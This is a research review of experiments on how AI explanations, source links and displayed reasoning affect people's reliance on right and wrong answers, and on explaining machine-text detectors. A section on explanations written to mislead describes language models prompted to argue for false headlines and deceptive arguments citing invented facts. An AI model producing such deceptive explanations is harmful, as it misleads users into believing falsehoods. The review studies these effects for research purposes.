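Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and links to sources each affect readers by showing 308 people answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta was right on four and wrong on four, but participants did not know this. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and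 with or without three links. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote the explanations, and Perplexity supplied the links.

| What came with Theta's answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People relied on answers without explanations or links more often when those answers were wrong, because the wrong answers to these questions sound more likely. The useful comparisons are therefore within each column. Explanations raised reliance on right answers by 11 points and on wrong ones by almost 5. Links raised reliance on right answers by 6 points and lowered it on wrong ones by 10. Adding links to answers that already had explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers from 82.8 to 76.9 per cent.

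Links without an explanation gave the highest overall accuracy in this experiment, about 53 per cent, but only because Theta was wrong half the time. If people relied on another assistant at the same rates, links with an explanation would give higher accuracy than links alone whenever that assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. A company that tests its product on average accuracy would therefore have good reason to include explanations, even though they increase overreliance.

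Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 19.5 per cent of the time without links, 24 per cent when they saw links but did not click, and still only 37 per cent when they clicked. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to click.

Participants also treated links as a sign of credibility. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68 per cent of those answers were wrong. Several participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had none. The links in this experiment were all genuine and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. Real chatbot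 citations often fail to support the statements beside them, so links may help less in everyday use, and their mere presence could do harm.

### Contradictions and follow-up questions

Three of the 12 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave a population of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent. This fits the finding that people caught GPT-3.5's errors mainly by noticing self-contradictions. However, the researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

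Seven in ten people accepted an answer even though the text beneath it contained the figures that refuted it. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems should highlight inconsistencies. This seems worth trying, since people could then check the claim with a simple division. It would not help them spot an explanation that is wrong throughout but consistent.

A reader can also ask the chatbot to explain its answer further. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then went through them again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or why the answer might be wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, people changed their final answer only three times. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. The study was too small to prove much, but the follow-up questions seem to have made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.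 Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked sources.

### Evidence on the same screen

If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the evidence beside the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, where 208 crowdworkers each considered eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. A 14-billion-parameter language model gave a verdict on each claim and stated its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

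In every version of the display, people most often named the evidence as most useful, whether or not the verdict was correct. Those who also had an explanation used the evidence less, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the evidence if they trusted it less. These results concern what people said they found useful, which may differ from what improved their decisions.

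The design probably exaggerates how much people want explanations when they can read the evidence themselves. In trial sessions, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore gave people in the main experiment five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which made the AI harder to ignore.

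A wrong explanation may also lead people to judge evidence less well, even when they read it. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those with passages alone, so they had evidently read the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people with passages alone. Si and colleagues don't report whether this difference was significant.

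### Crowdworkers and journalists

Most of these participants had no training in checking claims. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists on eight news items about the environment, crime and gender. Participants rated how truthful each item was, saw a rating they believed came from an AI system, and rated the item again. The researchers had in fact set the ratings themselves and deliberately made two of the eight wrong, so the supposed system was 75 per cent accurate.

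One group of participants saw only the rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a measure of the article's readability, and a third saw a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, which Schmitt and colleagues describe as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 per cent, while the journalists' barely changed, from 88 to 89 per cent. The crowdworkers did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. People in the GPT-3.5 experiment did not reach this complementary performance. The choice of news items probably explains much of the difference. For the AI's two wrong ratings, the researchers picked items that were clearly true or clearly fake, to make the mistakes easier to notice. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the model's mistakes fell on claims that people also found hard. It is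 doubtful that real systems fail mostly on cases that people find easy.

Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the level of experts. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both saw highlights, but not when both saw written explanations. But only ten journalists saw the written explanations, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Directly comparing crowdworkers with and without explanations would give better evidence, but the researchers compared each group of crowdworkers only with the journalists.

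Crowdworkers and journalists both agreed with the AI less when it was wrong, and journalists were more willing to disagree with it. Explanations and highlights both raised crowdworkers' trust in the AI.

### Explanations written to mislead

In these experiments, the wrong explanations mostly came from a model's mistakes or from the test design. Danry and colleagues studied explanations deliberately written to support a false verdict. They gave GPT-3, an older model than GPT-3.5, a news headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

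The published paper covers 589 people who rated headlines. A preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), has 1,192 participants because it includes another group that rated trivia, but its main results also concern headlines. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received AI feedback, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Roughly half of the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the others saw a label with an explanation, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

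Deceptive labels, which gave a wrong verdict without any reasons, raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so most of the effect came from the labels.

The evidence that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones is weaker. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false headlines. But someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation and down three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings leaned toward the truth, deceptive explanations would have had more room to change them, even if both kinds were equally convincing. The comparison with bare labels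 largely avoids this problem because people in both groups received false verdicts.

The researchers looked for traits that might protect people from deceptive feedback. They measured reflective thinking with three questions from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who scored higher were not significantly better at resisting deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. People who trusted AI less were less affected by deceptive labels, but the extra effect of an explanation did not depend significantly on how much people trusted AI.

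People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

Deceptive explanations misled people less about false headlines when their logic was invalid. Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was. One invalid explanation was that a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's expansion plans was true because Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both reasons could be correct even if Newsmax had no plans to expand. Belief ratings for false headlines were 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than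 with valid ones, a difference about as large as what explanations had added to the effect of labels. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This might help, but a deceptive explanation can also be a valid argument based on an invented fact. To recognise that, readers need to know the facts or have a source.

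### Tests with newer models

Two studies from 2026 used more recent models, although neither repeated the comparison between explanations and bare labels. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, explain right and wrong answers to exam-style questions. Each of 205 participants saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and chose a reason for the rating. Participants chose the explanation as their reason in about 65 per cent of cases, for both right and wrong answers. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, and the difference was not significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

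How much people trusted wrong answers depended strongly on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, they trusted wrong answers less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), but less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), where a reader can follow the steps without outside facts. Explanations that combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone were among the most effective at getting people to trust wrong answers.

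Fan and colleagues removed the explanations that another model rated least trustworthy, so their examples were more convincing than a typical chatbot mistake. They also measured trust rather than reliance.

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,360 deceptive arguments by Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, sorted them into eight strategies, and tested the strategies on 602 people. One argument in favour of emotional AI companions for teenagers cited safety protocols that did not exist. Contrary to the earlier results with GPT-3, people who scored low on reflective thinking or knew little about the topic were more vulnerable. The two studies may not conflict, because the arguments here concerned contested social questions, where people can change their opinion without being wrong about a fact. Still, the new result makes it risky to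 conclude from the GPT-3 experiment that reflective thinking offers no protection.

Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some distrusted particular statistics but still accepted the conclusion based on them, because the overall story seemed plausible.

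## Finding errors by reading a model's step-by-step reasoning

Readers who cannot look up a fact can sometimes still check an answer by following its derivation from facts they already accept. Take a school problem about a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch square tiles. A model asked for the area in square feet might write:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet.
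2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet.
3. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

Anyone who can multiply can confirm that the answer is 50, whether or not the model worked it out this way. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. If the starting facts are true and each step follows from what came before, the conclusion must be true, so even an unfaithful chain of thought can show that an answer is right. But the text has to state everything the conclusion depends on, and the reader has to be able to judge it and notice any mistakes.

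### Planting an error

To measure how well people notice mistakes, experimenters plant them:

1. Collect problems with known answers, and step-by-step texts that reach those answers correctly.
2. Change one step in some of the texts, for example by converting 120 inches to 12 feet, and record which step it was.
3. Show readers a mixture of changed and unchanged texts, and ask whether each contains an error and where.

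Detection is the share of flawed texts in which readers report an error, and location is how often they pick the right step. The false alarm rate is the share of correct texts in which they report an error. Detection means little without the false alarm rate, because a reader who reported an error in every text would score 100% on detection. Mistakes that models make on their own would be more realistic than planted ones, but experimenters would first have to agree on where each mistake was.

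### Six ways of setting out the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used planted errors to compare six formats for presenting reasoning. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, which covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The team kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format and planted errors in nine of them. Fifty people recruited in university classes each checked one of these nine problems in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

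| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Noticed an error | Picked the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 92% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Several solutions and a vote | 0% | 93% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 96% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 92% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 96% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

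Readers nearly always noticed when a text contained an error, whatever its format, so the formats differed mainly in how well readers could locate the error. The location figures cover only readers who named a step. Among all readers who saw a flawed text, 21 of 24 located the error in plain steps and 12 of 24 located it in the plan-then-solve format.

Chance does not easily explain that gap, but it comes from only six flawed texts per format, so two or three texts with unclear errors could account for most of it. There is some sign of this: none of the 12 readers who found the error in a plan-then-solve text could correctly say what kind of error it was, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. The difference in false alarms, 5 of 26 against 2 of 26, could easily be chance, and those counts include people who answered that they could not tell.

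Lim and colleagues emphasise that readers preferred formats that helped them less. The preference was slight, with 13 people choosing plan-then-solve as the most helpful format and 11 choosing plain steps. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose plain steps and only 6 chose plan-then-solve. Many readers therefore seem to have recognised which format helped them.

The participants were students, and the texts averaged fewer than four steps. Each format came from a different prompt, so the texts also differed in length, wording and detail. Because people saw the same problem six times, they could compare a flawed version with a correct one, which probably made errors easier to notice. Chatbot users normally cannot make this comparison.

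### Interactive displays

A designer can also keep the reasoning the same and change only how the screen presents it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), using school mathematics problems that took four to seven steps. They assigned 125 students to plain text or one of three interactive displays. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

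| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps, one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, and none was significantly better than another. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not significant. Students also rated the interactive displays as more engaging.

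The result for finding the wrong step is more convincing than the result for judging whether a solution was correct. Nine of the ten solutions were flawed, so someone who called every solution wrong would have judged 90 per cent correctly, more than any group managed. A display that only made students suspicious would therefore have raised their scores for judging solutions, but suspicion alone wouldn't have helped them find the wrong step. The study provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. It also can't show which feature helped, since the interactive displays all added both a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity.

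Reasoning models often write far longer texts than these. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays that group a long chain of thought into phases, each with a summary that readers can open to see the original text. Eighteen people each examined three chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text and one in each display. They described the model's strategy better with the displays and generally reported less effort, but they were not significantly faster.

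They also weren't more accurate at judging the model's answers with the displays. Seventeen of the 18 were right with the raw text, compared with 16 and 17 with the displays. There was almost no room for improvement because the problems were easy to solve without help, such as finding how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The gains in this study were in comfort and in understanding the text, and it remains open whether such displays would help with answers that are hard to judge.

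A mistake in a long chain of thought may also reveal little about whether the answer is correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a chain of thought depend on one another, found that 79.6 per cent of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0 per cent fed into an answer that was still correct. Someone checking an answer can save effort by working backwards from it and examining only the steps it depends on, since mistakes elsewhere don't affect it.

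### Missing premises and agreeable conclusions

An omitted premise leaves nothing on the page for a reader to find, unlike a planted arithmetic error. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with visible errors in a study of 800 crowdworkers. Each saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three planted flaws: a missing premise or step, a contradiction, or an invented detail.

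| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. That would make the omission harmless in some cases, but readers who fill a gap without noticing it may supply a premise they would have rejected if they had read it.

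Passing such a check is only weak evidence that an explanation is sound. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's explanations omit something important, and readers report errors at the rates in the table. Of the explanations they pass, 7.4 per cent would still have an omission. If the flaws were contradictions instead, the figure would be 3.9 per cent. With the detection and false-alarm rates for plain steps in the format study, it would be about 1 per cent, although that study used different tasks and let readers compare versions.

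Models that check explanations have the same weakness. One such model caught 31 per cent of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. It caught 79 per cent, with no more false alarms, when its instructions defined the three kinds of flaw. When asked to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90 per cent but also flagged half of the sound explanations as flawed. People would plausibly also do better if they asked what an argument leaves out, but the study did not test this.

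People's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion than on the quality of the reasoning. Ratings of agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, but this is weak evidence because a reader who finds an error has good reason to lower both. The researchers got better evidence by controlling which verdict the reasoning supported. For each situation, they prepared reasoning for the verdict that matched the label in an existing collection and reasoning for the opposite verdict. People gave an average trust rating of 3.10 to contradictory reasoning for the matching verdict, but only 1.97 to reasoning with no planted flaw for the opposite verdict.

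People also reported errors in 27 per cent of the unflawed explanations for the opposite verdict, compared with 4 per cent of those for the matching one. These reports were not necessarily mistakes, because a reader who rejects a moral verdict may reasonably conclude that one of the argument's premises is wrong. More worryingly, people caught only 31 per cent of omissions and 55 per cent of contradictions when they were inclined to accept the verdict, so readers have the most to gain from deliberately checking answers they already like.

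The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the share of people who reported an error to 40.5 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording and 50.4 per cent for cautious wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The error-reporting figures include responses to sound explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that a confident tone does make people miss real flaws.

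### Facts and steps the reader cannot judge

Even a complete argument doesn't help readers find an error if it starts from a claim they can't recognise as false. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model wrongly gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction is the right step, so checking the logic won't reveal the error.

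A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a sign that a step may be wrong. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 introduced a statistic with "but I'm not sure" while answering a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. Later steps repeated the statistic as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. Someone who read only the last few steps would have missed the doubt.

Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that checks facts and logic separately. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims, and translates the reasoning into formal logic to test whether each step follows from its premises. In a test on 13 chains of thought, it caught about 80 per cent of the errors that human annotators had found, but on average only about 31 per cent of the steps it flagged were wrong. A user would have to dismiss roughly two false alarms for every real error. Sixteen people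 who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but there was no comparison group, so the ratings don't show whether it helped them find more errors.

Readers can also lack the skill to follow the steps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong.

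| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, though the gain is uncertain because the groups were small. It did not help people catch wrong answers. Their acceptance of those was unchanged, at more than half. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade readers without informing them, but their results are more favorable than that, since acceptance rose only for right answers.

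People accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were 55.8 per cent accurate when they found it helpful and 66.7 per cent accurate when they didn't. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the text helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Even so, when a problem is beyond a reader's ability, feeling that they followed the reasoning is a poor sign that the answer is right.

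## Explaining why a text looks machine-written

A reader who suspects that a machine wrote a text usually has no outside fact to check that suspicion against, and the supposed author may have a reason to lie. Some teachers and publishers therefore use detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) imagine a professor whose detector rates a student's essay "95% AI". She accuses the student of cheating but cannot defend the accusation at a hearing because the detector gave no reasons for its rating.

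Knowing who wrote a text also does not show whether it is true or honest. Whether machine writing deceives readers depends on what they were led to believe, so the same essay may be cheating in one course and allowed in another. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) cites an estimate that language models helped with 13.5 per cent of biomedical papers written in 2024. Most of those papers were presumably honest.

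### Likely and unlikely words

Generated text is recognisable partly because the program that picks each token from a language model's predictions often considers only the most likely ones, a cut-off people don't apply when they choose words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set may hold one token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "In my bag I found a".

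Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how many human choices fall outside the cut-off. They gave human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news to five open-weight models and checked, token by token, whether a generator with a given setting could have picked what the writer wrote. The exclusion rate is

R = (1/T) Σₜ 1[xₜ is not in Sₜ]

Here xₜ is the writer's token at position t, Sₜ is the set of tokens the generator could pick from, and T is the number of tokens. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

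The rate averaged 18 per cent when k was 10, and 8 per cent when k was 50 or p was 0.9. It was 29 per cent when p was 0.6 and 4 per cent when p was 0.95. At 8 per cent, a 200-token passage by a person contains about 16 tokens that the generator could not have produced in those positions. The median human choice ranks first or second among the model's predictions, but the mean rank is between 50 and 155 because a few choices are very unlikely. These tend to be words that carry meaning. In a separate test on three GPT-2 models with k at 10, the cut-off excluded 42 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12 per cent of those in function words, such as "of" and "the".

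GLTR, a tool that Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush published in 2019, lets readers see this pattern. It runs a text through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Say that green marks ranks 1 to 10, yellow 11 to 100, red 101 to 1,000 and purple anything lower. A line from a restaurant review might then look like this (the ranks are invented):

| | The | soup | was | hot | and | tasted | of | pencils |
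|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 310 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 8,200 |
| Colour | green | red | green | green | green | yellow | green | purple |

A generator limited to the 50 most likely tokens could have written "tasted" here, but not "soup" or "pencils". If the line had ended "and tasted delicious", the last word would probably have been green. A long passage with very few red or purple words therefore looks machine-written, and the reader can see which words count for or against that conclusion.

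Green words do not prove that a machine wrote a text, however. Creo and Ranganath recall that in 2023 several news outlets reported that detectors had labelled the US Constitution as AI-generated. A model that has memorised a famous text will assign a high probability to nearly every word in it. Creo and Ranganath suggest that users would have forgiven the mistake more easily if the detector had indicated that it recognised the text.

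In controlled tests, the signal that a text is machine-written is strong. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two measurements, how predictable a text is on average and how varied its phrases are. The classifiers' mean AUC was about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for chance. One classifier trained only on output from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, scored 0.949 on text from newer open-weight models, almost the same as classifiers trained on those models' own output. This suggests that the signal comes largely from patterns that generators share.

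The cut-off is probably only part of the cause. One model's output became clearly harder to detect when it was generated with rules that exclude fewer human choices, but the results for the other model were mixed. Being harder to detect also does not make a text better. In a sample of 300 texts that people had rated for quality, the ratings had no significant relationship with the classifiers' scores for how machine-like the texts were.

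### How detectors give reasons

Many detectors are neural networks trained on labelled texts, and word ranks may not match what these networks respond to. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) therefore explained the decisions of three existing detectors with SHAP and LIME, which score individual words, and with a third method, Anchor.

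An Anchor is an if-then rule. It consists of a set of words A that are enough to hold the detector's decision in place, most of the time, while other words change:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z contains A ) > τ

In this formula, x is the original text, z is an altered copy, f is the detector's decision and τ is a threshold that the analyst sets. Suppose τ is 0.75 and a detector labels a text "machine". If 100 altered copies all keep "delve" and "crucial", and the detector labels 80 of them "machine", those two words are an Anchor. The rule is easy to read, but its strength depends on how much the copies differ from the original. To save computing time, Schoenegger and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the tokens in each copy, so the label might often have stayed the same whichever words they kept.

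A detector can also show similar passages from texts whose authorship is known. *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) finds passages in a collection that resemble those in the text, then checks whether more of them were written by people or by machines. For the phrase "stands as a testament to", it might show nine close matches from machine texts and one from a person. Like a nearest-neighbour spam filter, the detector bases its decision on these examples, so showing them is a faithful explanation. How well it works depends on the collection, which may contain no close match for an unusual human writer.

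Other detectors report measurements of style. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined GPTZero, a commercial detector that at the time displayed six such measurements, including readability and average sentence length. In one example, GPTZero labelled a text as AI-written while rating all six "Medium". It did not show how the measurements affected the label.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, fill that gap by showing how much each measurement contributed. Their system combines 22 features: 15 of style and readability, 6 of how predictable the sentences are, and the score of a separate neural detector. It computes a SHAP value for each, so the user sees the strongest evidence on both sides. The user can also subtract chosen contributions φᵢ from the detector's log-odds ℓ:

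ℓ′ = ℓ − Σ φᵢ

If the log-odds are 2.2, the probability of machine authorship is 90 per cent. Subtracting a contribution of 1.5 for repeated phrases leaves 0.7, or a probability of 67 per cent. The subtraction shows how much of the score SHAP attributes to repetition, but it does not predict the score for a version with less repetition. The interface includes a warning about this.

A feature's effect can be hard to understand even when its name is familiar. In the data used to train NOTAI.AI, an average sentence length below about 20 tokens counted towards a machine author, 20 to 27 tokens towards a human, and 29 to 36 towards a machine again. A teacher can understand "average sentence length: 32" and not know why it should count against a student. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues state that their explanations describe the detector's decision and do not establish who wrote the text.

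Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, gives its reasons in comments on particular passages. They trained a language model to copy out a text, mark passages that suggest a human or a machine author, explain each one and then give a verdict. One text about computer networks mentioned "two servers", then described one of them as both the server and the client. TELL marked the contradiction as a sign of machine writing. A reader can check this reason against the text, which isn't possible with a percentage score alone. But people also contradict themselves, so the comment is better evidence that the passage is wrong than that a machine wrote it.

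### Testing the reasons

Researchers have tested these explanations in very different ways, and only some of the tests involved people.

| Explanation | Who judged it | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36 students, shared among three methods | What label the detector would give | Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% |
| SHAP | The same study | The same task | 75.5% to 77.8%, not significant |
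| Anchor | The same study | The same task | 69.4% to 69.9%, not significant |
| Similar passages (ExaGPT) | People | Whether the detector's decision was correct | Better than with earlier explanations |
| Style features in sentences (NOTAI.AI) | Two language models | Whether the sentences matched the detector's evidence | 94.5% and 98.6% judged faithful |
| Comments on passages (TELL) | Five language models | Quality compared with human experts' comments | Preferred in 72.3% of comparisons |

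In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, students with a background in computer science first looked at some of a detector's decisions. They then predicted its decisions on new texts, saw explanations for the original set, and predicted the new set again. Their predictions got significantly worse after they saw LIME's explanations, yet students rated LIME highest for helping them understand the detector's decisions. It scored 3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 for SHAP and 2.57 for Anchor. No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected the predictions, but the SHAP and Anchor groups followed the same procedure and did not get worse.

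LIME may be popular because it showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. But those ten words were unreliable. In one test, the researchers joined random sentences from human and machine texts into a single document and checked whether the top-scoring word's source, human or machine, matched the detector's label. It did in 69 per cent of cases for SHAP, 59 per cent for Anchor and 55 per cent for LIME, compared with 57 per cent for random scores. LIME's scores for the same text also changed considerably between runs, so students may have learned patterns that were not there.

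The usual deletion test was of little help. For texts the detectors had labelled correctly, removing SHAP's ten highest-scoring words lowered accuracy by about as much as removing ten random words. This may be because detectors respond to any missing words, since people leave words out more often than machines do. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but consider SHAP useful for specialists inspecting a detector.

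The ExaGPT test comes closest to what a teacher needs, because deciding whether the label "machine" is correct amounts to deciding whether a machine wrote the text. The students who predicted a detector's labels had a different task, since they also had to predict its mistakes.

The tests judged by language models provide less evidence of usefulness. For NOTAI.AI, one model put the detector's features into sentences, and the judges checked whether it had copied them correctly. It mostly had, but a correct explanation of a wrong decision can still do harm. NOTAI.AI recognised 96.4 per cent of machine texts in its test data and mislabelled 5.3 per cent of human ones. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which machines wrote 100. At those rates, the detector would flag about 96 machine essays and 48 human ones, so a third of the accusations would be false, each accompanied by a list of reasons.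 Error rates would probably be higher in real use, because the test texts closely resembled the training texts.

TELL's result measures how plausible its comments are. During training, its developers rewarded comments that another language model rated as credible, and for the evaluation they used five more models to compare the comments. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, was the model they had built TELL from, although its ratings were close to the average. TELL's comments were also about a quarter longer than the experts'. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that human judges would have been better, but they could not afford them. They also found many misclassified texts in which they could not identify any signs of a human or machine author. A detector that must always give reasons will give them for those texts too.

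The TELL paper argues that explanations built into a detector are safer than explanations added afterwards, which can easily be unfaithful. But TELL's comments are self-explanations, which can also be unfaithful, even when they come before the verdict. The detector performs respectably by ordinary measures, with an AUC of 0.927. When it is set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human texts, it catches 64 per cent of machine texts.

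### A detector that relied on line breaks

Explanations can be most valuable when they reveal that a detector is responding to the wrong thing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of research texts that developers use to test detectors. Three contained abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of papers. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine abstracts were mostly single blocks. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2 per cent of the machine abstracts, so a program that only looked for double spaces would have been 99 per cent accurate.

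The researchers trained a simple classifier to find such flaws, using 27 surface measurements, including word length, punctuation and line breaks, but no information about which words a text contained. Its F1 scores on the three sets of abstracts ranged from 0.951 to 0.997, while the best of the three detectors they first compared it with scored 0.868. Because the classifier was simple, they could test each measurement separately and see that formatting was responsible for the high scores.

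They then tested whether public detectors depend on the same cue. They gave machine-written abstracts the formatting typical of the human ones, including line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks, without changing a word. As a control, they gave the same abstracts the formatting typical of machine texts. A detector's reliance on formatting is

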